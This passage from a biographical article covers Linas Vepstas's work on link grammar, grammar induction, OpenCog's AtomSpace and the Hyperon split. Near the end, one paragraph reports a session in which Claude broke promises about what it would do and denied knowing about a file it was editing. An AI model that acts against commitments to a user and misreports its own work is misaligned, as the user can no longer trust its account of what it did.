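The two theories can't be exactly equivalent either. Sleator and Temperley proved that link grammars are context-free, a standard class of formal grammar, while CCG can describe some patterns that no context-free grammar can, including unlimited numbers of crossing dependencies. Vepstas points out that a link grammar can imitate a crossing by ending a link at the word in the middle and continuing it with another link from that word's other side. But someone has to write this into the dictionary for each pattern, so it works only for a limited number of crossings. He concludes that the theories are equivalent "more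 or less", which is fair for ordinary sentences.

### Learning a grammar from plain text

Vepstas came to think that people shouldn't write these dictionaries. By 2019 the English one had about 2,000 rules and 7,000 test sentences, and he told Boubekki that it was impossible to fix one sentence without breaking another. He estimated that covering tweets, scientific papers and eighteenth-century prose as well would take tens of thousands of rules, too many to manage by hand.

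The 2014 proposal by Vepstas and Goertzel was to have a program learn the dictionary from text that nobody had marked up. It would start by counting pairs of words and calculating their mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

MI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the share of all pairs that consist of x followed by y, and p(x) and p(y) are the shares with x first and with y second. Suppose the program counts a million pairs. "Red" comes first in 1,000 of them and "car" comes second in 2,000, so chance would produce "red car" twice. If it occurs 64 times, that is 32 times the chance rate, and its mutual information is 5. If "the" comes first in 50,000 pairs, chance would produce "the car" 100 times. Even if it occurs 400 times, its mutual information is only 2.

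The program then links the words of each sentence into a tree, choosing the tree with the highest total mutual information. This idea comes from Yuret's *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction* (1998). Vepstas and Goertzel say such trees closely resemble the ones linguists draw.

Each tree gives the program some disjuncts. If the best tree for "the red car stopped" links "car" to the other three words, then "car" has the disjunct red- & the- & stopped+. At this stage every pair of words has its own link type, so there are millions of types. The program then looks for words that are used in similar ways. If the text also contains "fast car", "red bicycle" and "fast bicycle", the program can put "red" and "fast" in one class and "car" and "bicycle" in another, and replace four rules with one. It keeps a class only if that makes the whole description of the language simpler.

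Sometimes the program has to split a class again. "Sing" and "apologize" are both verbs, for example, but only "sing" can take a direct object, as in "sing a song to Vicky." The program then repeats the process with the new classes. Vepstas and Goertzel expected to get hundreds of link types and perhaps a thousand classes of words.

They also wanted to learn meaning in much the same way, for example by discovering that "Ben ate a cookie" and "a cookie was eaten by Ben" express the same relation. They were less confident about this. Children learn about objects first and grammar last, and a program that sees only text has to do the reverse. They thought it "quite possible" that the method would fail soon after the grammar stage.

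### Results and objections

An early run shows how hard even the grammar stage was. Vepstas had his program parse "this is a test" using counts from a body of text in which "a" occurred 14.7 million times. It made these links:

| Link | Mutual information | In OpenCog's hand-written grammar? |
|---|---|---|
| is – a | 2.86 | No |
| this – test | 2.81 | No |
| this – is | 2.19 | Yes |

The hand-written grammar links "test" to "is" and to "a". One sentence can't establish an error rate, but Vepstas and Goertzel had expected this kind of trouble with prepositions, because a word that occurs next to almost everything has low mutual information with any particular neighbour. They suggested measuring three words at a time or starting with children's books.

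Later tests were hard to interpret. Anton Kolonin, a colleague on the project, reported that one method of grouping words was "over-fitting", meaning it matched its training sentences too closely to produce a general grammar. In *Testing the same unsupervisedly learned grammars on different kinds of corpora*, Vepstas objected that four of the data points were "mostly useless and meaningless".

A cleaner test would be to generate text from a known grammar, have the program learn from it, and compare the two grammars. *Link Grammar version 5.9.0* (2021) added an experimental sentence generator that made this possible. But Vepstas (2013), in a guide to his software that he last updated in November 2022, lists such calibration as mothballed and "not really workable at the present time". This is a serious gap, because real English has no agreed set of link types to check a learned grammar against.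 He continued the main project and presented experimental results in *Grammar Induction* (2022) at an AGI conference in August 2022.

Mikhaylovskiy (2022), in *On Unsupervised Training of Link Grammar Based Language Models*, argues that the method's first step is wrong. Yuret calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given only the one word it depends on. Mikhaylovskiy says each probability should take into account every word on the path back to the root of the tree. In "she drank a cup of tea", the word "tea" is not much likelier than "steel" given only "of", but it is far likelier given "drank", "cup" and "of". If Yuret's formula is wrong, the tree with the highest total mutual information is not necessarily the most probable one.

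Mikhaylovskiy is right about the probabilities, but his objection doesn't invalidate the whole proposal. Vepstas and Goertzel used pairs only to get started, and a disjunct records all of a word's links. But the first disjuncts come from the first trees, so later rounds would have to correct the errors in those trees rather than build on them. Mikhaylovskiy ran no experiments to test whether they do, and says only that results from pair-based methods had been "unimpressive".

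A more basic objection is that natural language has no formal grammar for a program to learn. Denis Béchet's proof, listed in the bibliography of OpenCog's *Link Grammar Parser*, shows that a program can learn certain link grammars from sentences alone. This answers only part of the objection, because the proof covers grammars that limit how many disjuncts each word can have and assumes that the sentences come from such a grammar, which may not be true of English. Vepstas says that no small set of rules can describe English, but he concludes that a machine should learn a large set.

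Meanwhile, neural language models learned to write fluent English from unannotated text by predicting words, without producing a dictionary of rules. This removes much of the practical reason for learning a grammar, though it doesn't prove that grammars are unlearnable. A learned link grammar could still offer rules that people can read and correct, if it were accurate enough. Goertzel was already combining the two approaches by May 2020, when he and two colleagues published a method that used a neural model's probabilities to guide the learning of a grammar.

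Vepstas himself compared his work to large language models in November 2022, when he announced a version of the parser that could use a dictionary while the program was still learning it. He wrote that it was "not an LLM (yet)" but had some "transformer-like aspects", and that its grammars were symbolic. He liked the results but gave no measurements. He next wanted to look for patterns across whole paragraphs, but said he did not have enough time.

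## Maintaining the AtomSpace, OpenCog's graph database

The language-learning project keeps its word counts in the AtomSpace, a database that OpenCog's programs share. The AtomSpace holds data in the computer's memory as a graph, runs queries and rewrites graphs. It is Vepstas's largest project by number of commits, or saved changes. Open Hub lists 12,941 commits by him to its C++ code by November 2025, out of about 20,000 C++ commits across all his projects.

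### How the AtomSpace works

A node in the AtomSpace represents a single thing, such as a word, a gene or a robot. A link joins any number of nodes and can also contain other links. OpenCog calls both nodes and links Atoms. To record that Ben thinks Sophia is a robot, a program can put the link for "Sophia is a robot" inside a second link that connects it to Ben. An ordinary graph database connects only pairs of nodes, so it would need an extra node to represent the fact about Sophia.

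Two facts look like this:

```
(Edge (Predicate "is a") (List (Concept "Sophia") (Concept "robot")))
(Edge (Predicate "is a") (List (Concept "Tom") (Concept "cat")))
```

The word after each opening bracket gives an Atom's type. The Edge links a relation, "is a", to a list of the things it relates. Older code uses the Evaluation type for this. Each Atom exists only once, so a thousand facts about robots would share one "robot" node.

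A query is a fact with a gap in it:

```
(Meet (Variable "$x")
   (Present
      (Edge (Predicate "is a") (List (Variable "$x") (Concept "robot")))))
```

The AtomSpace looks for anything that can replace $x and turn the pattern into a stored fact. Here it finds one answer:

```
(Concept "Sophia")
```

Tom fails because his fact has "cat" where the pattern requires "robot".

Queries are themselves graphs made of Atoms, so a program can store them, find them again or write new ones. A program can also search in reverse, starting from an answer and finding the stored queries that it satisfies. This is useful for a chatbot, which must find the stored patterns that fit a user's sentence.

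Rewriting adds a template for the result:

```
(Query (Variable "$x")
   (Present
      (Edge (Predicate "is a") (List (Variable "$x") (Concept "robot"))))
   (Edge (Predicate "is a") (List (Variable "$x") (Concept "machine"))))
```

This produces the new fact that Sophia is a machine. The query works as the inference rule "every robot is a machine", and a program that picks and applies many such rules is a simple reasoning engine.

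Atoms never change once a program has created them. Anything that does change goes into a Value, which a program attaches to an Atom under a key. For example, the fact about Sophia could carry the numbers 0.99 for its probability and 0.6 for how much confidence the evidence justifies. When new evidence arrives, the program replaces the numbers without changing the fact. Values are small and quick to update because the AtomSpace doesn't index them, but a program can reach a Value only through its Atom, so it can't directly look up every fact with a probability above 0.9.

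In *Thinking About the AtomSpace*, the slides for a talk at an online OpenCog conference, Vepstas (2020) shows why this suits language and genetics. A vocabulary of 100,000 words has 10 billion possible pairs, but perhaps only 10 million ever occur. The AtomSpace needs Atoms only for the pairs that occur, and it stores each pair's count as a Value. A Value can also be a formula that the AtomSpace recalculates whenever a program reads it. Vepstas writes the formula for triangular numbers, x(x + 1)/2, as a graph of Atoms called Divide, Times and Plus. He admits this is verbose, but programs can search and edit it like any other graph.

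Ecosyste.ms' *OpenCog AtomSpace* reproduces the project's README, which claims a dozen features that no other graph database has "even dreamed of" but gives no comparative tests. Alexey Potapov, one of the main developers of Hyperon, the later redesign of OpenCog, offers some support for the claim. He found that no existing graph query engine could match variables in both the query and the stored data, a feature his team needed. That makes the AtomSpace unusual, though not necessarily faster or more useful than its competitors.

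### Who built it

The AtomSpace's basic design came from Novamente. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the AtomSpace as the centre of Novamente's system, which Goertzel, Cassio Pennachin, Andre Senna, Pei Wang and others developed. Novamente's AtomSpace already had links that could point to other links, and numerical weights on both nodes and links. Goertzel wanted to combine logic with probability in a method called Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN).

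Goertzel and colleagues credit Vepstas with designing and writing the pattern matcher, which answers queries. It began as a tool for finding patterns in the graph and grew into a programming system. Their credit is good evidence of his role because Goertzel's group had by then decided to build a different system.

It is harder to say who wrote the rest. The original pair of numbers for probability and confidence developed into Values, which can hold any kind of data. In 2020, Vepstas presented Values and the tools for large tables as new, but he didn't name the programmers in his slides. He describes the newer storage system as his own design.

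Vepstas was not in charge at first and probably took over gradually, well before 2023. In late 2008, according to the mailing-list message *joining opencog-dev*, experienced contributors asked Gustavo Gama to merge their work. In a January 2009 listing, Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues (2009) named Vepstas third among six OpenCog authors. The AtomSpace got its own repository in April 2015. In July 2023, Goertzel referred to the version of OpenCog that Vepstas was "maintaining / lead-developing".

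By May 2025, Ecosyste.ms had counted 28,809 commits by 161 people. Its measure of how evenly they shared the work implies that one person, almost certainly Vepstas, made about 58% of them. But commit counts favour those who stay longest and understate the work of Novamente's programmers, who had written much of their code before OpenCog existed.

Vepstas mostly approves his own changes. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / opencog / atomspace issue stats* covers 111 pull requests, or proposed changes, and he wrote 105 of them. All 111 were merged, after about four hours on average and with few comments. Bug reports and other issues took about two years on average to close. The AtomSpace had only two tagged versions by May 2025, so most users presumably build it from the latest code.

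He also makes other people's programs run faster. In *AGI Discussion Forum* (2021), an email thread that Goertzel started, Vepstas recalls that Mike Duncan asked him to speed up a genetics program, agi-bio, around Christmas 2019. Vepstas made it 20 times faster by reorganising the program's code, without changing the AtomSpace, which the program's developers had suspected was too slow. He made 10 or 15 changes that each gained between 5% and 30%. Because such gains multiply, fifteen changes averaging 22% make a program about 20 times faster. He then changed the AtomSpace to remember the results of repeated queries, which added another 30%.

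### Poulin Holdings and Aidyia

According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Vepstas was also a research engineer at Poulin Holdings and Aidyia from 2011 to 2014. He worked there on MOSES, a machine-learning program from the OpenCog project, and on combining the predictions of many models. OpenCog lists Aidyia among its financial applications, but there is no public account of what Vepstas built for Aidyia.

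The work for Poulin is better documented. Vepstas is the fourth of nine authors on a study by Poulin, Shiner and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting the Risk of Suicide by Analyzing the Text of Clinical Notes*, and Goertzel is the sixth. They compared three groups of 70 US veterans:

- veterans who died by suicide in 2009
- veterans who had been in a psychiatric ward that year and did not die by suicide
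- veterans who had not used mental health services

The researchers matched the groups by sex, age, hospital and disability status. They had drawn 100 suicide cases at random, but 30 of those veterans had no medical notes from their last year. For the rest, they used notes from the last year of life, up to the day before death.

Their software counted how often each word appeared in each patient's notes. A whole dataset typically contained 30,000 to 40,000 different words, including typing errors. The software kept the few thousand words that had the highest mutual information with the patient groups, a measure Vepstas also used for pairs of words in grammar learning. MOSES then evolved small programs that predicted a patient's group from these counts, by varying its candidates and keeping the ones that worked best. The researchers trained each model on four fifths of the patients and tested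 it on the rest.

| Models | Average accuracy | Individual results |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 59% | 46–65% |
| Word pairs | 64% | 52–69% |
| Sorting patients into all three groups | 65% | up to 67% |

Guessing among three equal groups would be right a third of the time, so the notes contained a signal. Part of that signal may have reflected how much care patients received, since the groups averaged 27, 61 and 77 notes per patient, and more notes mean higher word counts.

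The authors hoped that doctors could use such a system to screen seemingly healthy patients, but 65% accuracy is far too low for that. Suppose that 10 out of 20,000 patients will die by suicide within a year, and that a test is right 65% of the time both for those 10 and for everyone else. It would flag six or seven of the 10 and about 7,000 others. The authors acknowledge that they studied only 210 people and had not tested whether the method could predict suicides in advance.

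Word counts have since become the standard baseline. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* tested language models, without further training for the task, on the notes of a large group of veterans. The models matched or outperformed word counts in several clinical settings.

### Robots at Hanson Robotics

From 2014 Vepstas worked for Hanson Robotics, the maker of the humanoid robot Sophia. The Lifeboat Foundation describes his work as connecting what a robot senses to its conversation, its movement, and its models of itself and the world.

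The public OpenCog repository includes Ghost, a chatbot that could take in visual information and control a robot's movements, and OpenPsi, which chose the robot's actions and modelled psychological states. Another part turned RelEx's grammatical relations into logic. A separate package handled sight, hearing and motor control through ROS, a common software system for robots. The repository credits decades of work by students, professors and engineers, so readers can't tell from it which parts Vepstas wrote.

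An older copy of the AtomSpace's README, which OpenCog's partner SingularityNET still hosts, lists robot control and chat as current applications. The May 2025 version lists them as dead, abandoned for "various theoretical and political reasons", but doesn't explain the political ones. By 2021 some of the robot code no longer compiled, and its maintainers had moved the useful parts elsewhere. But in April 2021 Goertzel said his team was still using OpenCog in Grace, a robot for elderly care, and making its own fixes in code that was mostly not public.

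### The split over Hyperon

By about 2020 Goertzel and several colleagues wanted to rebuild OpenCog almost from scratch. They complained that it was hard to use and didn't scale. Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected it to Torch, a program for neural networks, and found OpenCog much too slow to keep up. The new system, Hyperon, would have an AtomSpace that could spread over many computers and a new programming language, later named MeTTa.

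Vepstas objected in April 2021, warning Goertzel that rewriting software from scratch is usually "a dire mistake" and that most of the exceptions are expensive and years late. He also argued that the AtomSpace was already distributed. A program could connect to an AtomSpace on another computer, copy Atoms in either direction, or have the other machine run a query and return the results. It could also save Atoms on a local disk through RocksDB, a database from Facebook, which he said was 10 or 12 times faster than the older Postgres storage.

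Adrian Borucki, another member of the list, replied that this was a remote AtomSpace, not a distributed one. In a distributed system, 100 machines might each hold part of the data, search it at the same time and pool their answers. Vepstas answered that he was providing the "mechanism", like a fleet of trucks, and leaving the "policy", like how to dispatch them, to users. A short program could forward a query to 23 machines and collect the results. He had started a repository for such programs the previous summer, but nobody was interested, so he stopped.

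Borucki had a point. According to the README, in 2025 users still had to decide for themselves which data their AtomSpaces exchanged, and ready-made programs existed for only two simple arrangements.

Vepstas also argued that no one had shown a need for a distributed AtomSpace. He wanted to see a working program that was too big or too slow before anyone designed a solution. Goertzel responded with several examples. Limits on memory and speed had restricted his biology database to a small share of the knowledge he wanted and made a grammar-learning experiment impractical. A search for patterns in past chains of reasoning had been "incredibly slow". He said recent improvements didn't come close to solving these problems, and conceded that designing the new system first was faster but riskier.

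The agi-bio case supports Vepstas on speed, since the fault was in the application. It doesn't support him on memory, because a faster program still can't hold more data than fits in the machine. Goertzel was right to treat memory limits as a separate problem.

They also disagreed about design. Vepstas's pattern matcher can carry out calculations and change the graph in the middle of a search. In Hyperon, the matcher only matches, and MeTTa handles the rest of the program's logic around it. The earlier query would look like this:

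```
(Sophia is a robot)
! (match &self ($x is a robot) ($x is a machine))
```

The first line stores a fact. In the second, the exclamation mark makes MeTTa run the expression immediately, and "&self" refers to the program's own AtomSpace. The result is "(Sophia is a machine)".

### The 2023 proposal

In May 2023 both sides were planning a new OpenCog website, so they had to decide what to call the two systems. SingularityNET had been calling the older one "OpenCog Classic", a name that Goertzel said began as a bad joke about Coca-Cola. Vepstas proposed four names instead. "Classic" would cover only abandoned work, and the system he maintained would be "OpenCog AtomSpace". He also proposed "Hyperon", and "Incubator" for unfinished experiments.

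He also suggested running MeTTa on top of the existing AtomSpace and had written a prototype. He expected "a huge performance boost and instant scalability", because his code was already tuned and could handle much larger datasets than Hyperon could at the time. He called it "a kind of insurance policy" for Hyperon, but predicted that Goertzel's team would reject it without considering it.

Goertzel replied on 10 July that he could see "some short-term advantages", but his team was focusing on a new AtomSpace, written in Rust and closely tied to MeTTa. A group under Greg Meredith was also translating MeTTa into rholang, a language designed to run many tasks at once. Goertzel expected an early version by the end of August and admitted that it was not ready for serious use.

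Neither Vepstas nor Goertzel gave any measurements. With the prototype, they could at least in principle have tested the speed claim by running the same MeTTa programs on both systems. Goertzel was choosing between a system that worked and one he expected to be better later. Vepstas's prototype is still in the Incubator. Hyperon now has its own Distributed AtomSpace, which the Hyperon forum describes as an extension for very large knowledge bases.

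### The Fossils

The name "Fossils" came from another member of the list, Ivan V. Vepstas liked it and used it in place of "Classic" for the abandoned components. They include:

| Component | What it was for |
|---|---|
| PLN | Reasoning with uncertain facts |
| Unified Rule Engine | Applying chains of rules |
| Attention | Choosing which Atoms to work on |
| Ghost | Conversation and robot movement |
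| RelEx and R2L | Turning sentences into relations and logic |
| MOSES | Evolving programs to fit data |

For each one, he tried to write a post-mortem explaining the idea, what went wrong and what others could learn. He put these on OpenCog's wiki so that people who disagreed could add their own conclusions. The list includes RelEx, which he had maintained himself.

OpenCog now describes the Fossils as "educational and fun" but unworkable, although parts may be worth salvaging. Goertzel's group would not accept that for all of them, since in 2023 it was still planning to build versions of PLN, MOSES and the attention system in MeTTa. A component can fail even if the idea behind it is sound, and in some cases the two sides may disagree about whether the idea failed or only the component.

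### Current work

OpenCog describes the AtomSpace as active, stable and supported as of 2025. Most of the newer research is about getting live data into it. The Sensory project connects the AtomSpace to the outside world, and Motor controls what the system focuses on. Agents adapts the language-learning software, which processes text in large batches, to learn while interacting with its surroundings. Atomese-SIMD sends data to graphics processors. These projects could lead to Values being used for live sound and video, which they seem best suited to. According to the README, Values looked promising for both, but developers had hardly used them for either.

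Vepstas's larger aim is to extend the idea behind Link Grammar beyond language. In his 2020 talk, he treated the word "throw" as a jigsaw piece with a connector for a subject on the left and one for an object on the right. A rule of logic can be a piece that takes in two statements and produces a third, and a chemical reaction can be a piece that takes in some molecules and releases others. Vepštas (2025), *Diary*, proposes a single system that assembles such pieces and could construct proofs, simplify equations and solve scheduling or design problems.

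Vepstas acknowledges that a theorem prover could perhaps do a compiler's job, but far too slowly. He believes mathematics can be used to transfer fast methods from one field to another, but gives no working example. He calls building the system "damn near impossible" and compares it to boiling the ocean.

By 30 October 2025 he was using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write code. A few days later he described a disastrous session in which Claude did things it had promised not to do, repeated its mistakes, and denied knowing about the file it was editing. Until then, longer sessions had given him better results. He wondered whether his constant criticism had made this one worse.

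Open Hub counted 2,807 commits to the AtomSpace in the year to 19 January 2026, up from 667 the year before. The use of Claude may explain part of the increase, but so could smaller commits, and the number of contributors also rose from one to three.

OpenCog says that its commercial projects "don't pay the bills" and that it has far more ideas than time or funding. It offers businesses paid, full-time support and invites investors to get in touch. Vepstas is the contact for both.
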